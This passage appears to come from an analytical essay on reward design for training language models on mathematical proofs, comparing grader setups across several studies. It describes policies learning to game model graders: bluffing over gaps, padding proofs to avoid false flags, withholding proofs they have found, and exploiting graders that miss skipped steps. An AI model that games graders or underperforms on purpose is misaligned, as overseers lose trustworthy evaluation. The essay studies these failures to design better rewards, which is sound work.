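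A policy trained on proofs might similarly learn to declare every difficult lemma unproved, including those it could prove. Che and colleagues recommend making the model always answer and report its confidence, and deciding only after training which answers to withhold. With $c$ now the reported confidence and $Y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2.$$

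The weight $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. At $\alpha = 0$, an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.76 if the model reports that chance accurately, but a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 gets 1. At $\alpha = 2$, the value they used, the first answer averages 1.56 and the deliberately wrong one still gets 1.

For proofs, the policy could attempt every lemma and state the probability that its argument is sufficient, somewhat like DeepSeekMath-V2's self-assessment. But the guarantees assume that a program determines $Y$. With a model grader, the policy would learn to predict what the grader accepts.

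### Deductions and terse proofs

The deduction also lowers the score of a sound proof when the grader wrongly flags it. Let $f$ be the probability that the grader flags a terse but sufficient proof of the lemma. A flagged proof's score falls from 7 to $5-P$, so the average loss for such proofs is $f(2+P)$ marks. If $P$ is only just large enough to remove the gain from bluffing, this loss equals $2f/d$.

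With $f$ at 10 per cent, a terse proof loses an average of 0.25 marks when the detection rate $d$ is 80 per cent and 0.67 when it is 30 per cent. A grader with a lower detection rate needs a larger deduction, so each false alarm removes more marks. If $f$ is higher than $d$, a terse proof scores less on average than admitting the gap, and the policy would score higher by withholding a proof it has found.

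The policy can reduce false alarms by writing more. If spelling out every derivative lowers $f$ from 10 to 2 per cent, the longer proof gains 0.53 marks on average at a detection rate of 30 per cent. The extra detail may make the proof easier to follow, but restating definitions and expanding routine algebra would raise the score just as much if they lowered $f$ equally. Qu and colleagues saw QED-Nano's outputs grow noticeably longer during training. Those outputs include the model's reasoning, which often lengthens in reinforcement learning, so the growth isn't good evidence of padding.

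Telling the grader to be strict doesn't solve this. Ma and colleagues compared flexible instructions with ones that told the grader to follow the marking scheme literally and penalise any deviation. All three models they tried gave lower marks under the strict instructions, which made two of them more accurate. But all three became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Agreement with the experts' order fell from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3 and from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

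It would help more to list the permissible omissions for each problem. The USAMO scheme accepts a complete proof of the lemma by Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of real roots by counting sign changes in the coefficients. It doesn't specify whether the words "by Descartes' rule of signs" are enough, so one grader could accept them as a citation while another could give no marks for merely stating a theorem.

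### The cases compared

The table shows the main designs side by side. None of the training experiments compared rewards with and without credit for an admitted gap in a proof.

| Case | What the grader had | What earned marks | What it overlooked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMC markers | Proof and marking scheme | An outline with an unproved central lemma, 8 of 10 | Not measured | Marking rules |
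| Yuan and colleagues, outcome reward | Final answer | Any route to the right answer | Miracle steps, neglected preconditions | Training |
| Yuan and colleagues, rubric reward | Whole solution | Predicted rubric score | Flaws in 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 | Training |
| Madiraju | Problem and solution | A verdict that the answer follows | 78–99% of solutions with a deleted step | Fixed solutions |
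| Wang, Shi and colleagues | Answer and rubric | Claims that the answer was complete | A missing derivation | Training on science questions |
| Ma and colleagues, ProofGrader | Proof, reference solution and marking scheme | Checkpoints, and sometimes a structure like the scheme's | Some false central claims | Fixed proofs |
| Qu and colleagues, QED-Nano | Proof and marking scheme | Checkpoints, including some for stated facts | Not measured in training; Gemini passed skipped algebra in the final tests | Training |
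| Shao and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 | Proof alone | Complete proofs and accurate self-assessments | No published rate for missed gaps | Training |
| Nie and colleagues, OSVerify | Whole proof, then its parts | No marks, only acceptance or rejection | About 30% of invalid Putnam proofs before training | Fixed proofs |
| Random spot checks | A sample of steps | Reasons supplied on request | Gaps outside the sample | Arithmetic only |
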